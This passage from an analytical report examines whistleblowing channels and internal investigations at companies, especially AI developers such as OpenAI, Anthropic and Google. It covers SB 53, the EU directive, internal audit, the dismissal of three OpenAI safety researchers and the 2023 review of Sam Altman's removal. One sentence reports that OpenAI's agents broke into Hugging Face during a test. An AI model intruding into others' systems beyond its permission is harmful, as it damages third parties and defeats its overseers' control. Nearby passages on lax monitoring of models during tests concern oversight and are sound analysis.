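The figure can also mislead in the other direction. Before the reform, the unit might have investigated only the ten easiest of its 40 complaints, excluding any about a director, and proved eight. If it published the rate per investigation, the figure would be 80 per cent. The choice of denominator matters a good deal in practice because agencies such as UNHCR investigate only a small share of the complaints they receive.

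In this example, the number of proven cases is a better guide than the rate, but only because the amount of misconduct stays the same. If the reform deterred some misconduct, the unit would eventually have fewer cases to prove. To judge a unit, a governing body would need an estimate of the amount of misconduct (the first row), perhaps from an anonymous survey of staff experiences. It could also have outside investigators re-examine a sample of closed complaints, including all those against senior officials. This check would be especially useful because it would show whether the unit had closed cases it should have pursued.

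### What the number of hotline reports means

A large number of hotline reports can mean that a company has a lot of misconduct or that employees trust the hotline. Stubben and Welch (2020) faced this problem in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, which analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. Human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9 per cent of the reports. Only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had required the hotlines for accounting complaints.

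Companies that received more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of the research. A company whose use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher, a large but not extreme difference, had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The researchers concluded that the reports let managers deal with problems before they reached court.

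This is good evidence against treating a high number of complaints as a sign of failure. Many executive teams had told compliance officers that their goal was to receive no reports at all, according to an article by the two researchers for NAVEX Global (2018). A company can easily achieve that by not telling staff about the hotline.

The evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits is weaker. In the draft, companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, so good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. The researchers could not read the text of the reports or identify the people involved. They also compared how much companies used the systems, not who supervised the investigators, so their results are only indirectly relevant to reporting lines. If staff trust an independent unit more, it should receive more reports.

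### Companies that choose a senior compliance chief

*To control or to compromise?* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2021) found that American companies with a higher-ranking chief compliance officer were more likely to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials. The researchers concluded that promoting the compliance chief can make it easier for a company to take risks.

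A simpler explanation is that companies with a high risk of bribery have more reason to appoint a senior compliance chief. An oil company bidding for government contracts in many countries needs one more than a grocery chain does. The researchers also found that auditors charged higher fees to companies with a prominent compliance chief, even if no violation had occurred. That fits the simpler explanation at least as well as theirs, because auditors charge risky clients more.

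The same problem would affect any comparison of companies by reporting line, and it is uncertain even how common each line is. *Compliance reporting lines are changing. But does it really matter?*, an article by the recruitment firm Leonid, cites a 2025 survey by the trade publication Compliance Week in which 39 per cent of compliance chiefs reported to the general counsel or legal department, 29 per cent to the chief executive and 11 per cent to the board. A year earlier, 43 per cent had reported to the chief executive. Companies seldom reorganise that quickly, so part of the change probably comes from differences in who answered the survey each year.

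Ethisphere, which gives awards to companies for ethical conduct, reports that about 70 per cent of its winners keep the function within the legal team. The figure covers only winners, so it does not show that the legal department is the better place for the function. Even a comparison with companies that did not win would not explain why each company chose its structure.

### Sending test complaints

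Researchers can avoid part of the measurement problem by making the complaints themselves, because they then know exactly what a company received. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent four invented concerns to each of nearly 250 companies, about manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had a fault that hindered reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong website. About one in ten did not reply in a reasonable time.

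Soltes drew the companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed firms, spread the messages over two months and waited two weeks for each answer (Soltes 2018, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, working paper). He also found that 13 per cent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports, and that companies with several recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

Large companies usually have a compliance department, so smaller ones would probably have done worse. The university's lawyers worried about liability, so Soltes wrote the messages as requests for advice about something that might happen. He did not answer follow-up questions. His results show whether somebody read the message and replied, but not whether anyone would have investigated.

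Soltes stresses the difference between a hotline and an investigation. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody at ADT had investigated them adequately. In one case, callers had reported a theft more than seven times over two years, and the company lost more than $100,000. The manager estimated that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

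A governing body could adapt Soltes's method to test a reporting line by submitting a realistic complaint about a senior manager and recording who saw it, how long they took and whether they tried to send it back to the manager's department. Very few people could know about the test beforehand, but the manager would have to be one of them. Otherwise the governing body would be putting a false accusation on an innocent person's file.

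## Reporting channels and investigators inside AI developers

Like other employers, companies that build advanced AI models receive complaints about harassment, bribery or false expenses. They also receive complaints that a model is dangerous or that the company has skipped a safety test. These safety complaints are often about a decision by the company's leaders, which makes it even more awkward to decide who should assess them.

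OpenAI was the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and in December 2025 Anthropic was about to become the second, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI appear not to have followed. Their general codes of conduct or short statements about protecting employees give little detail on who would investigate a safety complaint. The table summarises what is public about six companies.

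| Company | Who receives complaints | Who investigates | What the board hears | If an executive is accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, Compliance, human resources, Legal, Security or an anonymous line | Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Possibly serious misconduct and some safety concerns | A conflict of interest check, but no separate procedure |
| Anthropic (breaches of its scaling policy, 2025 version) | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No department named | Regular updates on substantial breaches | Reports about the officer go to at least one director |
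| Google, including DeepMind | Managers, human resources or a compliance helpline | A specialist team, if the accused is an executive | Results of cases against executives | The same specialist team |
| Microsoft | Managers, human resources, Legal or a reporting line | Teams in human resources and the legal department | No general rule known | A board committee and a law firm, in one known case |
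| Meta | Managers, human resources, Legal or a reporting line | No detailed public account | Accounting complaints, as US law requires | No public procedure known |
| xAI | No detailed public account | No detailed public account | No detailed public account | No public procedure known |

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

The policy OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. It defines misconduct as a breach of the law or company policy, or conduct that endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct.

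An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the Global Security Investigations team or the Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024 and accepts anonymous reports. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, typically to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and others, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.

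All four investigating teams are ordinary company departments, and the policy gives none of them a functional reporting line to the board. The policy has no procedure for a complaint against the chief executive, another senior executive or a director. The conflict of interest check might send such a case elsewhere, but the policy does not name who makes the check or who would take over the case. OpenAI's board hired a law firm after it dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but the policy does not specify when the board would hire one again.

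The board's role also became vaguer between the two versions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee. Under the 2026 version, OpenAI "may" notify the committee, depending on the seriousness of the allegations, so someone in management decides whether a case is serious enough for the directors. The 2024 version also prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous complainant. The main text of the 2026 version omits this ban, although OpenAI states that it cannot access the data that would identify a user of the Integrity Line.

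OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. It encourages employees to raise them first in ordinary discussions about research and product launches, because judging them often takes a lot of background knowledge. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts and can either conclude that the right people are already making the decision or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

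The distinction is reasonable for many safety disputes. If two researchers disagree about whether a test was strict enough, neither has necessarily done anything wrong, and treating their disagreement as a disciplinary matter would discourage discussion. But Compliance mainly checks whether the right decision-makers had enough information, so it can close a concern if senior executives considered the risk and accepted it.

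For example, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI in October 2026, citing The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, does not report whether the two employees also went to Compliance. If they had, Compliance could have followed the policy exactly and found that the executives had already made the decision.

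### Anthropic's process for breaches of its scaling policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published its process for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes the published policy as partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An employee who suspects that the company has skipped a test required by the scaling policy can use this process, but reporting harassment by a director requires a different procedure.

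Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic had to have a way to pass reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. The company promised to investigate reports, protect the people who made them from retaliation, and document any correction. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and general trends. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

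The officer is an expert on the policy but has a conflict of interest, because the officer is also responsible for carrying it out. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took on the role in October 2024. A report that the company had misread a test result would go to someone who may have approved that reading. The route to the board helps if the employee names the officer, but a junior researcher may know only that a test is missing, not who decided to omit it. The board includes directors chosen by a trust with no financial stake in the company.

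The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, found in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic listed three channels through which staff could report safety concerns. In reply to the institute's survey, Anthropic also gave details on confidentiality and on protection for people who report to outside bodies. Its *Voluntary Commitments* separately lists channels for outsiders, including a form for security flaws and an email address for users. The channels for outsiders help Anthropic find faults in its products but are not designed for complaints about its executives.

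### Google and the settlement of 2020

Google's rules on accused executives came from a scandal unrelated to AI safety. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had agreed to pay Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million when he left in 2014. An internal investigation had found a sexual misconduct allegation against him credible. Rubin denied it. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out in protest. The organisers argued that human resources put management's interests first because senior managers assessed its performance.

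Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sued its directors and officers over the payments. In a September 2020 settlement, Alphabet agreed to stop forcing employees to take harassment, discrimination and retaliation disputes to private arbitration, and to limit its use of confidentiality agreements. It barred severance pay for anyone dismissed for misconduct or under investigation for sexual misconduct or retaliation. It also promised $310 million over ten years for diversity programmes, and an advisory council that included outside experts.

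Google announced that a specialist team would handle allegations against executives and report the results to the Audit Committee. OpenAI's policy contains nothing this specific. Under the severance rule, Google also can no longer avoid a dispute by paying an accused executive to leave before the investigation ends.

However, the committee hears the result only after someone has assessed the complaint, chosen the investigators and written the findings. An allegation that never became a case might not reach the committee. Google's founders also hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so the directors on the committee depend on them for re-election. The arrangements may have changed again since 2025, when Alphabet agreed in a separate antitrust settlement to create a board committee for risk and compliance.

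The settlement does not cover complaints about AI safety. Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, can use the general helpline, but Google has not published how it would investigate a complaint that DeepMind's leaders released a model too early.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's handling of a complaint against its co-founder Bill Gates is a rare example of a large technology company investigating one of its most powerful directors. In 2019 an employee complained that Gates had sought an intimate relationship with her in 2000. A committee of the board investigated with the help of an outside law firm. Gates left the board in March 2020, reportedly before the investigation finished. His spokeswoman said his departure was unrelated to the matter and that the affair had ended amicably.

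In November 2021, Microsoft's shareholders voted, against the board's advice, for a report on how the company handles sexual harassment. Microsoft hired the law firm ArentFox Schiff to review its policies and its investigations of directors and senior executives, and published the firm's report a year later. The episode suggests that the board was willing to take a case away from management, though a future board could choose not to.

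Meta lets staff report to managers, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous reporting line. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are listed companies, so their audit committees must have procedures for accounting complaints. This duty does not cover a researcher's concern that a model helps people make weapons.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published the least. The risk management framework it issued in August 2025 mentions protection for employees who take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This is useful to someone who has decided to go outside the company, but an employee with a complaint about Musk would still not know who inside xAI would read it.

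### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Large frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

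The channel is for "covered employees", staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, this is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An accountant who overhears executives discussing a hidden test failure is therefore probably not entitled to use the channel. The channel also does not cover harassment complaints.

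The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The exception releases the company from its duty to inform the accused but still allows it to do so. The Act also does not require the investigator to be independent of the accused. If an employee accused the chief executive, the general counsel could supervise the inquiry, and the general counsel and all the other officers who work for the chief executive would still receive the quarterly report.

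The exception also depends on whom the employee accuses. If the two OpenAI employees had used this channel to report that nobody was monitoring the new models properly, without accusing particular executives of wrongdoing, the report would have gone to the executives who had dismissed their warning. It would also have gone to the directors, which is probably the most valuable part of the rule because management cannot decide that a report is too minor for the board.

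In its published policy, OpenAI promises an update within 30 days for reports of misconduct, but for safety concerns it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. The policy does not describe monthly updates for safety concerns or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may have separate internal rules for reports under SB 53, which requires monthly updates on an investigation. If it relies on the published process, that requirement is hard to reconcile with its statement that reviews of safety concerns are not formal investigations.

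SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside safety organisations are not on this list. In court, an employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report.

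New York's RAISE Act, a similar AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, appears to have no equivalent rule on internal reporting channels. State labour law already protects employees who report a substantial public danger to a supervisor or public body.

### The European Union's impartial person or department

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more workers. Private employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the person who made it what they have done. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of the AI Act.

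The directive does not define impartiality in terms of reporting lines. Its preamble calls for independence and no conflicts of interest, but it allows smaller companies to give the role to a compliance, human resources or legal officer, the chief financial officer or a board member. Many of these people work for the chief executive. OpenAI names its Compliance department as the impartial function for its European staff. This is probably lawful, but it makes no special provision for complaints about the executives above Compliance.

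European workers have more options outside the company, because they can report directly to a public authority. The directive also protects disclosure to the press in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. An employee who distrusts the internal investigators can therefore avoid them, as long as the complaint is about a breach of EU law.

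### Outside assessments of the policies

AIWI rates how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, and warns that it does not judge the quality of those systems or any record of retaliation. A company could therefore earn a good rating for publishing an excellent policy that it ignores in practice. Still, publication lets employees compare policies before they need one, and lets outsiders notice changes such as the new wording on OpenAI's Audit Committee.

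Transformer, a publication about AI policy, questioned how much of OpenAI's 2024 policy was public relations. Earlier that year, the company had faced criticism over exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they disparaged it. In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 partly meets the requests concerning the board and regulators, but neither the law nor OpenAI's policy provides a route to an independent organisation.

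AIWI's main legal objection is that internal policies rarely give American employees enforceable rights, because most employment contracts let the company dismiss staff at any time. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if going to a regulator were equally risky. The figure therefore does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

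Journalists expected the new laws and competition to bring more disclosure. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could pressure other companies to follow.

### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a different safeguard in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023. He argued that AI developers should have a team that checks whether the company manages its risks properly, as banks and other large companies already do. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

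Schuett follows what internal auditors call the three lines model. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is specialists, such as risk and compliance officers, who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their work. At an AI developer, researchers might test a model for dangerous abilities, a safety team might set the threshold for concern, and the auditors would check whether the tests took place and the threshold was applied.

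Schuett expected three benefits from auditors. They could find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks than it gets from executives who want to release a product, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee whose manager had ignored a failed test could go to someone whose job was to inform directors and who did not report to that manager.

He acknowledged that audits slow a company down, which matters to developers competing to release models, and that senior management can win over the auditors. Auditors must also be able to recognise poor safety practices, and few people understand both audit and advanced AI. A team that checked only whether staff had completed the required forms might reassure the board without finding much.

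Norman and colleagues found that internal auditors can be more wary of an audit committee than of management, which is another reason for caution. An auditor at an AI developer might be just as nervous about telling directors that a model is dangerous shortly before its release. To handle complaints about particular people, the team Schuett proposes would also need staff with investigative skills, or a way to refer those complaints to someone with such skills.

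The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused to sign the code. The commitment covers how developers manage risks from AI models, so it does not settle who would investigate an executive accused of misconduct.

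### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers from its AI safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an internal investigation. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for the outside inquiry into the attack by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks.

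The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak. The company's global security investigations team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

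Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week after the first meetings, OpenAI called the three into separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

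OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It did not say what the information was. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

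The researchers say they were given different reasons for being fired. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was told orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said she was told it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had reported it immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

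OpenAI's account is plausible. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and someone had apparently leaked one. The January policy lists using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties as examples of misconduct. Disappearing messages also make it impossible to check what an employee shared. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. An employer may also have legal reasons not to publish its evidence against former staff.

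Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said in their letter that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

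Other critics pointed to OpenAI's record. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the company might have had good reasons it could not share, but thought earlier cases made scepticism fair. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had sent directors a memo about weak security. According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner says the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him rather than warning him. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

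Google had a comparable dispute in February 2021, when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, after an internal investigation. Google said she had taken confidential documents out of the company. She had been searching her files for evidence of how it had treated her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, whose departure two months earlier had caused a public controversy. In such cases the company may have both a genuine security complaint and a motive to remove a critic, and outsiders cannot tell which led to the dismissal.

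At OpenAI, the global security investigations team did the interviews and asked for the phones. The public does not know who ordered the investigation, whom the team reported to, who decided on dismissal or whether any board committee reviewed the file. Under the January policy, the investigators would have reported their findings to "the appropriate manager", and telling the Audit Committee was optional. If a senior research or security executive made the decision, that person may also have disagreed with the researchers about safety. Korbak, for example, had raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

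The same security team is one of the channels OpenAI's staff can use to report misconduct. An employee who has just seen it investigate three outspoken colleagues may be reluctant to bring it a complaint about an executive, even if the dismissals were justified. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

SB 53 may only partly protect the researchers. Their warnings to superiors could count as protected reports if they concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, but their conversations with Greenblatt and METR probably would not, since neither is a protected recipient. OpenAI's policy similarly promises protection for reports to public authorities but does not mention independent safety organisations.

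The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such organisations. Anthropic set more explicit rules in October 2026, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers it dismissed had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

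## Company boards that investigated their chief executives: OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI's security team could investigate three researchers because none of them had authority over it. The chief executive does have authority over it, and he also oversees the compliance, legal and human resources departments that handle other complaints. Only the board of directors is above him. A board investigating its own chief executive usually forms a special committee, a temporary group of directors without a stake in the matter, which hires an outside law firm. OpenAI's board did this in December 2023, after dismissing and rehiring Sam Altman. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and its board did the same in November 2026 to investigate Jensen Huang.

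### How a special committee works

Company directors can meet by phone within hours and dismiss a chief executive the same day. But they are often close to the chief executive, who is usually also a director, may have helped to recruit several of the others, and controls most of what they hear about the company between meetings.

The board starts by passing a resolution that names the committee's members, describes what they should examine and lets them hire advisers at the company's expense. The committee's lawyers tell the company to preserve its records. They copy phones and computers, read the documents and interview witnesses, often leaving the accused until last. They report to the committee, which either decides what to do or makes a recommendation to the full board, depending on the resolution.

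It can be hard to choose committee members who are independent of the people they investigate, as a 2003 Delaware ruling on the software company Oracle showed. Shareholders had accused four Oracle directors, including its founder Larry Ellison, of trading on inside information. The board appointed a committee of two Stanford professors, who had become directors after the trades, and they recommended ending the lawsuit. The judge, Leo Strine, refused because the committee had not proved its independence. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor, another was a generous donor to the university, and Ellison had been discussing a large gift to it. Strine did not accuse the two professors of bad faith, and the accused directors later won the case.

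Most misconduct inquiries never get this kind of scrutiny because the company does not need a judge to accept the result, and the directors themselves decide whether they are independent enough.

The scope of an inquiry can determine its result. In 2019 the board of McDonald's learned that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had a relationship with an employee. Outside lawyers interviewed both of them and searched his phone, and he told the lawyers there had been no others. He left that November with a severance package worth about $40 million. After an anonymous report in July 2020, the company searched its email servers and found evidence of relationships with three more employees. He had approved a share grant for one of them. McDonald's sued him, and in 2021 he returned more than $105 million in cash and shares. The first inquiry was right about the one relationship, but the directors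 also needed to know whether he was telling them the truth.

Lawyers also have to decide whether to write a report. An opponent in a later lawsuit might obtain it, and publishing part of it can weaken the company's claim that the rest is privileged. Many firms therefore brief the committee orally. This protects the company but leaves later directors and regulators with little to check a public summary against. A director who joins a year later and receives a new complaint about the same person may have only a colleague's memory to rely on.

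The committee also has to decide whether the accused will stay at work during the investigation. Karim Khan, for instance, still managed likely witnesses during the first six months of the outside investigation into him. A board can put a chief executive on paid leave more easily than member states can suspend a prosecutor, but investors may take the leave to mean that the executive is guilty.

### The removal of Sam Altman

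On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned the same day. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back, with a mostly new board.

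The old board dismissed Altman without first asking a law firm to establish the facts. Some of what it relied on became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The case went to trial in 2026. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when Altman was dismissed, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He had not shown the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

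His fear is common among people who accuse a superior, and it is a good reason to keep the early stages of an inquiry secret, but a weaker reason to dismiss someone without hearing him. Investigators at the United Nations, for example, can collect documents in secret but must then let the accused answer. OpenAI's directors could have hired lawyers to secure the company's messages over a few days and then put the allegations to Altman. Sutskever said in the deposition that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced.

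### The WilmerHale review

The new board's special committee consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. On 8 December 2023, 17 days after the decision to rehire Altman, they retained the law firm WilmerHale. Neither man had taken part in the dismissal, which made them better placed to judge it than Adam D'Angelo, the one director who had voted for it and stayed. But both had joined the board through the agreement that brought Altman back. If they had concluded that he should leave, they would have had to undo that agreement and might have provoked another employee revolt.

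WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024, after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI published the special committee's summary, which contains findings in favour of both sides.

Several findings supported the old board:

- It had the discretion to dismiss Altman.
- Its public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
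- It had believed that removing him would ease management problems, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

Others supported Altman:

- His conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The dismissal did not stem from worries about safety, security, finances, the speed of OpenAI's work or what the company had told investors and other outsiders.
- The old board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving him a chance to respond.

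WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors, which leaves open whether he had misled them. The lawyers also confirmed that the old board's public statement truthfully gave its reasons for dismissing him, but that finding does not establish that its accusation about his candour was correct.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is also narrow, because very little short of a serious crime obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. The directors needed to know whether his conduct had given them good reason to dismiss him, but the summary includes only the conclusion that they were free to do so. Taylor's committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him, and the directors expressed full confidence in both Altman and Brockman.

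Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with a former director with more grace. Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found safety concerns were not behind the dismissal.

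His answer did not address her complaint. A director can lose trust in a chief executive who gives inaccurate answers about safety, even if she does not think any product is dangerous. The committee's summary did not settle the dispute either, because it did not set out what Altman had told the directors or whether it was true. A few pages of factual findings, without the names of junior witnesses, would have shown whether Toner's examples were accurate.

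According to the summary, WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times on its progress and conclusions. The summary mentions no written report, and OpenAI has not published one, so outsiders have only the client's account of what its lawyers found. That account may well be accurate, but the two directors who approved it had already backed Altman in public.

When the review ended, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees. Three outside directors joined the board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Altman also rejoined the board. He had been chief executive without a board seat during the review, which kept him out of the boardroom while the committee discussed him, but he still managed many of the employees the lawyers wanted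 to interview.

OpenAI's hotline would probably have helped in 2023, because executives who were unhappy with Altman had no established way to raise their concerns with directors. But the departments that investigate hotline reports still answer to him.

### Altman's outside investments

OpenAI did not explain in March 2024 which conflicts of interest the stronger policy was meant to address. Altman had told the US Senate the year before that he held no shares in the company, but he owned stakes in many other businesses, some of which sold to OpenAI or hoped to. A chief executive in that position can make money from his company's contracts even if he gains nothing from its profits.

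Toner said that Altman had, among other things, not disclosed to the board his control of the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI described his ownership as temporary and transferred control to another manager in spring 2024.

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed a partnership with Reddit, in which Altman was a large shareholder. The company announced that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. The following month The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's stakes in more than 400 companies were worth at least $2.8 billion. Taylor defended Altman, saying he had been open about his investments and had followed the company's rules.

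The Reddit procedure is the standard way to handle such a conflict, and it works reasonably well for one large deal that everyone knows about. But it depends on the chief executive disclosing his interests and on somebody noticing when a deal affects them. The colleague who takes over the negotiations still reports to him and knows what he owns. Recusal does not help much with smaller decisions that never reach the directors, such as which start-up a team tests first. To check these, the board would need someone outside the chief executive's control to regularly compare a full list of his holdings with the company's suppliers, customers and partners.

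Taylor's assurance carries some weight because he had access to Altman's disclosures. But he was also the director who had led the review that ended with an expression of full confidence in Altman. An outside auditor's opinion on whether Altman had followed the policy would have been easier for a sceptic to accept.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

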